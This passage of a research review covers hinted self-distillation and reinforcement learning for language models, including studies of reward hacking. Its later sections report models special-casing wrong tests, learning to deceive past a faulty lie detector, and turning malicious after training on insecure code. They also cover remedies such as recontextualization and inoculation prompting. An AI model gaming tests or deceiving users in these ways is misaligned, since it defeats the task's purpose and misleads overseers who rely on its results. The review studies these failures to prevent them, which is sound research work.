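
| Model, thinking on | Before | After | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
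| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | 5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | 1% |

The last difference could be chance. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo models scored at least as well after training as before, but with a limit of 32,000 or more, they scored the same or worse. Training had cut the average answer from about 19,400 tokens to 15,400. Shorter answers help when the limit would have cut off longer ones, but when there is plenty of room, the model loses text in which it might have found its mistake.

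The training attempts stopped at 4,096 tokens, and this limit alone could have taught the models to be brief. Kaur and colleagues checked this by training Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-8B as the teacher under the same limit. The student's score rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher's prompt had no solution but fell to 35.0% when it included one, so the solution does harm that the limit doesn't explain. Giving the teacher only the final answer kept the models closer to their original performance on long answers.

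They also counted *forks*, positions where even the most likely next token has a probability below 25%. For Qwen3-4B with thinking on, putting the full solution in the prompt reduced the typical share of forks from 8.3% to 3.5%. For an instruction-tuned model, which answers without a long reasoning phase, the share stayed near 6%. Changes in the trained students were smaller. Verification words fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per thousand tokens, and backtracking words only from 6.45 to 6.29. Such a small change in vocabulary can hardly explain a 17% loss, and Kaur and colleagues don't claim to have established the cause.

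The contrast with instruction-tuned models is also weaker than it sounds. Two such models gained 0.6 points each, but they were trained on the number puzzle Countdown rather than on the mathematics collection. Their gains came entirely from better scores on new Countdown puzzles. On the three competitions, one model stayed at 45.7% and the other fell from 39.2% to 38.7%. One of the two thinking models trained on Countdown gained 1.6 points, more than either instruction-tuned model.

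### How a loop favours its commonest solutions

Suppressing doubt makes the model settle on an answer sooner. When the demonstrations come from the model's own successes, they also affect which answer it settles on. Most of them use a common method, because that method produces most of the successes, and the teacher then favors attempts that resemble them.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues derive where this leads. If π₀ is the original model, d a correct demonstration and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from π₀, the best policy under their self-distillation objective is

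π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp( E[ i(y; d | x) ] / (1 + β) )

Here i is the pointwise mutual information between a whole attempt y and the demonstration, and E is the average over demonstrations. Suppose the model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. Then six out of seven demonstrations use A. The other numbers below are invented.

| Method | No demonstration | Demonstration of A | Demonstration of B | Average i |
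|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 | +0.29 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 | −0.35 |

With β = 0, the ratio of A to B grows from 6 to 6 × e^0.64, or about 11, even though both methods are correct and the reward does not favour A. If the process repeats from there, 92% of the demonstrations use A, and the ratio grows further.

The derivation assumes a frozen teacher. A teacher that is repeatedly updated towards the student should narrow the range of solutions faster, because each shift in the student also shifts the teacher. Kim and colleagues saw a similar feedback loop with words expressing doubt. When the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at each step, answers shortened more sharply and accuracy fell further than with a frozen teacher.

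### The narrowing that ordinary reinforcement learning causes

GRPO can also concentrate a model on one method without any hint. For a policy that chooses among A, B and failure, a plain policy gradient changes each option's logit by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. In the example, the average reward is 0.7, so the logit of A rises by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and that of B by only 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, because the model uses A more often. After one step of size 1, the ratio of A's probability to B's rises from 6 to about 7.

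The difference comes from the optimum that each kind of training moves toward. When reinforcement learning includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, its optimum keeps the ratio at 6, because both solution methods earn the same reward and their probabilities are therefore multiplied by the same factor. Self-distillation has a narrower optimum. In a toy problem with two equally rewarded regions, GRPO with such a penalty kept both regions, whereas self-distillation settled on one at every penalty strength.

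Real training rarely reaches its optimum, and which method reduces a model's variety of solutions more can depend on the setting. In Rath and colleagues' experiments, GRPO reduced the number of different answers per problem by 1.3, while self-distillation with a hint reduced it by only 0.3. But they ran self-distillation only once, and it barely changed accuracy, so the model may have learned too little to lose variety. Much of GRPO's reduction also reflects fewer wrong answers.

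Remedies for the general problem do not change the teacher's hint. Robert and Qader describe two. One lets reinforcement learning raise the probability of rare tokens further in each update, and the other keeps the model close to its original behaviour on problems it already solves. The direction of the KL divergence also matters. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) found that reverse KL lowers a student's entropy and forward KL raises it.

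### Remedies for the narrowing that hints cause

**Training on selected tokens.** *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) found that after ordinary distillation with reverse KL, 6.8% of the student's tokens had high entropy, compared with 18.5% of the teacher's. Its method adds forward KL where the teacher is uncertain, so that the student still gives probability to several continuations. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) instead confines self-distillation to part of the response and adds guidance from reflection on the attempt. With Qwen3-4B on five tasks, it produced more varied wording than SDPO and raised average accuracy from 67.0% to 72.8%. Without the reflection, accuracy was 67.6%, so nearly all of the gain came from the guidance, not from training on fewer tokens.

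**Showing part of the solution.** AR-OPD, one of the methods in Robert and Qader's review, computes the teacher's probabilities with only the first half of the reasoning in the teacher's prompt, then moves them 60% of the way towards the probabilities with the full solution. If "wait" has a probability of 0.15 with half the reasoning and 0.02 with the full solution, the student's target is 0.15 − 0.6 × 0.13, or about 0.07. AR-OPD reduced the use of shortcuts by more than 20%. Another method, ATESD, adjusts how much of the solution is in the teacher's prompt according to how fast the student is learning. It raised accuracy by 0.95 to 2.33 points on three Qwen3 models, but that doesn't show whether the students kept a wider range of methods.

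Varying the demonstrations didn't help in either of Nicolicioiu and colleagues' tests, although in the example with methods A and B, equal numbers of demonstrations of each would lower the ratio from 6 to under 4. Three teachers with different demonstrations did no better on pass@16 than one. On the graph task, the demonstrations came from models trained to use varied routes, but the students still used few routes, however varied the demonstrations were. The model's tendency to demonstrate the method it uses most therefore can't be the whole cause. The teacher's own bias towards certain methods or the reverse KL may narrow the student even when the demonstrations are balanced. Robert and Qader report that using a rubric in place of a solution does preserve variety, but with only modest gains in accuracy.

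**Moving away from the teacher.** Shen and colleagues reverse the signal. Their method, AntiSD, adds to GRPO's advantage a term proportional to

−½ [ ln(1 + e^uₜ) − ln 2 ]

For the two tokens in the earlier table, this gives −0.20 for "so" and +0.30 for "wait". The bonus for an unlikely token cannot exceed 0.35, which stops extreme tokens from dominating. Moving away from a teacher has no natural end point, so the program switches the term off when the teacher's entropy falls below 93% of its starting level. Without this switch, training collapsed on two Qwen models around step 90.

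The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO, towards the teacher | GRPO, away from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.7% | 57.4% | 30.6% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 47.6% | 51.3% | 45.9% | 62.8% |
| Olmo3-7B-Instruct | 40.4% | 43.0% | 41.1% | 48.3% |
| Olmo3-7B-Think | 62.0% | 64.1% | 62.6% | 66.2% |
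| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.5% | 59.1% | 34.5% | 66.8% |

This remedy produces the largest gains of any discussed here, and they don't come from narrowing the range of solutions the model finds. On HMMT 2025, Qwen3-8B trained with it scored about 13 points higher than with GRPO when given one attempt, and 7 to 10 points higher when given 32.

Much of AntiSD's improvement may come from restoring behaviour the model already had. The starting scores for Qwen3-8B match those of the untrained model with thinking off. AntiSD raised the model's average from 19.2% to 68.7% on the three competitions that Kaur and colleagues also used, but they measured 63.5% for the untrained model with thinking on. AntiSD's gain over GRPO was smallest, at 2.1 points, for Olmo3-7B-Think, which already reasoned at length.

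It is also unclear whether the teacher needs the right solution. Training collapsed when Shen and colleagues removed the teacher, but they didn't try moving away from a teacher with an unrelated solution. Shrestha and Tessier may have done so by accident in the runs with a very tight cap, where the solution to a different problem worked better than the right one.

In theory, the training target in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (Yu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is the teacher's distribution reweighted by reward, which makes good responses more likely and bad ones less likely. The paper reports better average results than earlier self-distillation methods on mathematics and tool use. In practice, though, each update compares one response from the teacher with one from the student and always treats the teacher's as better. A correct student response that expresses doubt and then recovers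 would still rank below a confident answer from a teacher that has seen the solution.

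## What unrewarded behaviour can a model pick up from hinted training?

*Reward hacking* means scoring well by a route that defeats the purpose of the task. It usually happens because training rewards it. In *Steering RL Training*, a Qwen model learned to game its training environment in every observed run within about 80 to 100 steps, and did so 79% of the time in evaluation. Penaloza and colleagues removed a tool for passing customers to a human agent from their customer service tasks because it consistently led to reward hacking.

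Hinted training can teach unwanted behaviour even when the reward is right. The verifier usually checks only the final answer, but the update raises the probability of every token in a successful rollout. If a prompt shaped the rollout and the trainer deletes it before the update, the model may also learn reasoning habits that the prompt encouraged but that earned no reward themselves.

### Training on honest answers only

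Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested this with short Python problems. Each problem came with several test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, one test expected a function that should return the smallest of three numbers to return 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only by treating those inputs as a special case, and the researchers counted any answer that did so as a hack.

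The experiment went as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote answers under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests, even if that meant special-casing the wrong ones, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and filtered out any remaining hacks. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples, either with the system prompt still in place or with it removed.
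4. They measured hacking on held-out problems of the same kind, both with and without the system prompt.

The model hacked significantly more often after training with the prompt removed than it had before training. It hacked less after training with the prompt in place, as one would expect from practice on honest answers. Removing the prompt amounts to training without the hint on successful attempts only, as in STaR.

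The researchers also trained on answers that were all hacks. Training on these with the prompt removed produced the most hacking of any version. More surprisingly, training on honest answers with the prompt removed produced nearly as much hacking as training on hacks with the prompt left in.

Each training example included reasoning before the code. A language model judge found that this reasoning mentioned the test cases in 50% of the honest examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified a wrong test in 20%. On the smallest-number problem, the model wrote that it could add a workaround for the wrong test if required, then wrote the correct function. Most examples were less suspicious than this one. In a random sample of ten, Azarbal judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

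The "perfect labels" show whether an answer hacks, not whether it is correct. One of those ten answers is meant to count the swaps needed to sort a list of 0s and 1s, but it returns 1 for the already sorted list [0, 1]. This looks like an ordinary bug and gives the model no obvious reason to special-case tests.

### How honest answers could teach hacking

Azarbal and colleagues think that training reinforced the reasoning along with the answers. This could happen because the bare update gives each token in a successful rollout a push of 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Suppose that without the system prompt, the next token of some correct code has a probability of 0.95, while a token that starts a remark about passing the tests has a probability of 0.02. The code token then gets a push of 0.05 and the remark token gets 0.98. The model already wrote honest code most of the time,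 so it mainly learns to think about the tests.

A model that thinks about the tests more often can hack more often, even if it gets better at resisting. Suppose a model hacks only after saying it intends to pass the tests, and training raises the share of answers with such a statement to 32%, the same as in the training data. The other numbers below are invented.

| Model | States the intention | Hacks after stating it | Hacks overall |
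|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely considers the tests, before training | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| The same model after training | 32% | 30% | 10% |
| Often considers the tests, before training | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| The same model after training | 32% | 30% | 10% |

The same data doubles hacking in the first model and cuts it by three quarters in the second. Azarbal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers with the prompt removed. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before this training.

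They ran these tests to check a second explanation, *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by another model with that trait, even though the text doesn't seem to express it. This effect should disappear when the two models have different origins. But for every model they tried, training with the prompt removed led to more hacking than training with it in place. They conclude that the visible content of the reasoning accounts for at least part of this increase. Subliminal learning may add to it in GPT-4o-mini, where the increase was largest.

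### Objections to the experiment

Imperfect filtering is unlikely to explain the effect, though it is the simplest objection. Azarbal replied that the dataset was small enough to check a large part of it by hand. The researchers had also searched the reasoning for words such as "test" and "incorrect", and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. They had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picks between an honest program and a special-cased one, so no judge is needed to tell them apart.

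Another critic suspected a selection effect. On problems where a hack is hard to write, talking about hacking without doing it may be the most hack-like thing a model can do. If the filter removes the problems where hacking is easy, the rest could still push the model towards hacking. The critic gave 80% odds that keeping one honest answer per problem would at least halve the effect on other models. Azarbal replied that sampling ten answers per problem had already kept many problems with high hack rates in the data.

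The critic also proposed removing examples that state an intention to pass the tests. Azarbal predicted that if this halved the mentions of tests, the effect would shrink by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. The lower figure for GPT-4o-mini fits the idea that subliminal learning contributes to the effect in that model. Training on the code without the reasoning would be a more direct experiment, and Azarbal agreed that it would be valuable. If hacking still rose, the wording of the reasoning couldn't be the cause.

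A third dispute is over comparing training on honest answers with the prompt removed to training on hacks with the prompt left in. One commenter called the comparison misleading because both the answers and the prompt differ. Training on hacks with a prompt that asks for them partly teaches the model to follow instructions, so it may hack less without the instruction. Someone who wanted a model to hack would remove the prompt, and with the prompt removed from both, training on hacks led to more hacking than training on honest answers did.

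The commenter is right about the comparison with the model trained with the prompt left in, but the main result doesn't depend on it, since hacking also rose above the untrained model's level. The objection does weaken the evidence from other models. Leaving the prompt in teaches a model to stay honest under pressure, so hacking more than that model doesn't prove that removing the prompt taught hacking. In both GPT-4.1 models, hacking fell whether the prompt was kept or removed. Among the models that didn't supply the experiment's data, hacking rose only in GPT-4o. Honest answers written under a neutral prompt would make a better baseline.

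Critics also questioned the claim that the training and test data have the same distribution, because only the training answers exclude hacks. But the problems in both sets come from the same source, so unfamiliar tasks can't be the cause.

Alex Turner, who supervised the work, thinks the result supports his view that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A commenter separated two versions of this claim. The experiment supports the first, that training strengthens a written line of reasoning. It doesn't test the second, that training strengthens the internal computation that produced the text, because a gradient step favours any change that makes the same text more likely.

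The researchers say that this effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack today, and they tested it only on one coding task and its multiple-choice version. It matters for hinted training because a correct verifier does not prevent it. An automatic prompt search could produce a template that emphasizes passing the tests, and the bare update could then teach the model that emphasis even if every rewarded answer was honest.

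### Recontextualization: reversing the prompts

If removing a bad prompt can teach bad behaviour, the opposite change might prevent it. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the model writes answers under a prompt that discourages some misbehaviour, then trains on them under a prompt that permits or requests it. For deception, the first prompt might include "be honest to the user" and the second "lie to the user". The reward stays the same.

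Suppose the model must choose between an honest answer and a hack at one position, and the reward wrongly accepts both. With a neutral prompt, it gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. With a prompt that asks for hacks, it gives them 0.40 and 0.60. A rewarded answer then gets these pushes:

| Rewarded answer | Trained under the neutral prompt | Trained under the prompt that asks for hacks |
|---|---|---|
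| Honest | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Hack | 0.95 | 0.40 |

The model learns much more from honest answers under the second, permissive prompt, because that prompt tells it to hack, and it learns less from hacks. Fewer of the answers are also hacks, because the model writes them under a prompt that discourages hacking. The updates apply to the permissive prompt, so the benefit still has to carry over to ordinary prompts, as skills do under the hinted update.

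The first experiment used requests that named an easily gamed measure of quality, such as the number of keywords. A judge scored 50 answers per request from GPT-4.1-mini on that measure alone, and the model trained on the best ones. Ordinary training increased gaming, while recontextualization reduced it below its starting level. Using the same prompt to generate the answers and to train on them increased gaming, whether the prompt was neutral, encouraged gaming or discouraged it. A general instruction to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better than one that named the specific trick, so trainers may not have to predict exactly how a model will misbehave.

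The second experiment again used Python problems with one wrong test. This time the reward was the number of tests passed, including the wrong one, so it favoured hacks. Recontextualized models generally did better than models trained the ordinary way, whether the prompt at evaluation encouraged hacks, discouraged them or was neutral.

In the third, Llama-3.1-8B learned to write emails with a reward model whose training data came from a faulty lie detector. The data ranked lies that the detector missed above true answers, and true answers above lies that it caught. The detector caught 70% of lies, so a typical lie would usually rank below the truth. Lying earns more reward than honesty only if the model finds the kinds of lie that the detector tends to miss. After about 300 steps of GRPO, all four versions of recontextualization earned more reward than ordinary training when deceptive answers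 counted as zero. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model could also keep deception low, but it limited how much reward the model learned to earn.

### What recontextualization costs

A trainer rarely knows how faulty a reward is, so Azarbal and colleagues also tried a detector that caught 95% of lies:

| Training | Deceptive answers | Reward, counting deceptive answers as zero |
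|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 0.92 |
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 1.90 |
| Recontextualized | 6.0% | 1.71 |

With this detector, ordinary training did better on both deception and reward. The difference in deception is about 1.5 standard errors and could be chance. The 10% loss of reward is nearly two standard errors, so it is more likely to be real. Accepting that loss could still make sense for a trainer who suspects a serious flaw in the reward.

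Recontextualized models also became slightly worse at following instructions in some tests, though their general knowledge showed no consistent decline. The weaker instruction-following is predictable. Every training prompt in the lie-detector runs asked for a lie, but early on only about a quarter of the answers were deceptive, so the model practised ignoring its instructions. The models also became less likely to misbehave on request, which is welcome in most uses but can hinder a developer who wants to test for a flaw.

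Like the bare update, recontextualization trains the model on responses under a different prompt from the one used to generate them, so it could destabilise methods that expect on-policy data. It might also stop working in longer runs if the model comes to behave the same way under both prompts. Azarbal and colleagues didn't see this, but their runs were short.

### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* is a related method for training on data that already contains bad behaviour. The trainer adds a request for that behaviour to the training prompts and leaves the request out when people use the model. By the same arithmetic as before, training on the data changes the model little if the request already makes the behaviour likely.

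*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tests this on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on insecure code becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. When the training prompts described the model as a malicious, evil assistant, it did not behave this way under default prompts. But it had still learned the behaviour. The system prompt "You are evil" easily brought it out, and prompts about writing code, even "You write secure code", did so to some degree. The method had tied the behaviour to certain prompts, and a developer could trigger it with a harmless instruction.

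*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites an earlier finding that inoculation works better when the request brings out the unwanted behaviour more strongly. The paper's own inoculation prompts often failed to produce the behaviour at all, possibly because the original model refuses harmful requests. The best of ten rewordings asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". A model with thorough safety training may therefore be harder to inoculate, because it won't misbehave when asked.

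In reinforcement learning, inoculation is less straightforward because the model writes its own training data. A prompt that asks for hacks makes the model write more of them, and if the reward accepts hacks, training strengthens them. In the keyword experiment above, gaming increased when the same kind of prompt was used both to generate responses and to train on them. But Anthropic found that inoculation reduced the spread of reward hacking into other misaligned behaviour in research models trained on coding environments from its production reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible, since a model could keep hacking on its training tasks without becoming more misaligned elsewhere.

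### Deliberative alignment: removing a good prompt

The effect that made GPT-4o-mini hack more can also be useful. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced *deliberative alignment*, in which a model writes reasoning and answers with a safety specification in its prompt, then trains on them with the specification removed. The aim is for the model to apply the rules without seeing them. Training strengthens the reasoning as well as the answer, so the model can learn to consider the rules when it decides what to do.

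Azarbal and colleagues report that deliberative alignment has substantially reduced covert behaviour, though its developers judged the reduction insufficient for future models. The lie-detector experiment by Azarbal and colleagues includes a simpler version of the same idea. In one run, the model wrote answers under an instruction to be honest, then trained on them under a neutral prompt. With the weak detector, this earned more reward than ordinary training when deceptive answers counted as zero. Removing the honesty instruction for training limited the harm from a bad reward in this case, but under neutral test prompts, none of the recontextualized models deceived less often than before training.

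### Leaked hints

The bare update can also teach a model to cite a hint that isn't in its prompt, as P²O's sphere problem showed. On the base-b problem, the model might write "as the hint suggests, cancel the b", which is harmless. In a research summary or a medical answer, it might appear to cite a source that doesn't exist.

Penaloza and colleagues, whose π-Distill method trains the hinted and unhinted views of a model together, noticed that a few tokens, including the word "hint", consistently had a very high KL divergence between the two views. They added a penalty for using such tokens, but it made little difference to final performance. However, task scores are a poor measure of whether an agent mentions hints, because it can do so and still make all the right tool calls.

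In some leaks, the model copies the hint's contents. Penaloza and colleagues asked each model to turn a record of a larger model's actions in a successful attempt into a short hint, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B consistently returned the raw record or its tool calls. The researchers left self-written hints out of that model's experiments.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaAnchor*, compare ways to prevent leaks. They train models to read several related papers and propose a new research idea. The hint, called an anchor, comes from a real paper that built on them. The anchor describes what each earlier paper contributed and lists criteria that a good proposal should meet. In their self-distillation method, Qwen3-8B writes proposals with the anchor in its prompt, then trains on those proposals with the anchor removed from the prompt.

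For each safeguard, they generated 50 proposals, five for each of ten problems. They read every proposal and also searched for phrases such as "the rubric says". A language model judged how many of the criteria each proposal met.

| How the model receives the anchor | Proposals that leak | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, with no safeguard | 100% | 83.6% |
| As its own expert knowledge | 0% | 100% |
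| As single keywords | 0% | 52.2% |
| As a description of a good answer's qualities | 4% | 100% |
| After its first draft, for self-criticism and revision | 4% | 100% |
| Through steps of exploring, reflecting and refining | 4% | 95.5% |
| As weights showing which criteria matter most | 2% | 70.1% |

Without a safeguard, every proposal leaked. Presenting the anchor as the model's own knowledge removed the leaks without lowering quality. Reducing the anchor to keywords also removed them, but lost much of its useful content. The small differences in leak rate between the safeguards mean little, because no leaks in 50 proposals is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. The leaks counted for self-criticism and for the exploring steps were false alarms caused by ordinary uses of the word "criterion".

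These figures measure whether a proposal openly refers to or quotes the anchor, but a proposal can use the anchor's information without doing either. The criteria come from one later paper, so if a proposal meets all of them, its main idea probably came from the anchor. On a separate set of 924 problems, with no anchor in the prompt, the untrained model met only 10.9% of the criteria, and self-distillation raised this to 16.3%. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the model could meet most of the criteria only because it had seen them. Training on such proposals may teach the model to present an idea as the conclusion of its reading when the reading alone wouldn't have led to it.

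Chen and colleagues don't compare models trained with each safeguard, so it isn't clear which safeguard leads to the best model. Their reinforcement learning version avoids leaked references by showing the anchor only to the judge that scores the proposals. It also did best on the 924 problems, meeting 24.6% of the criteria.
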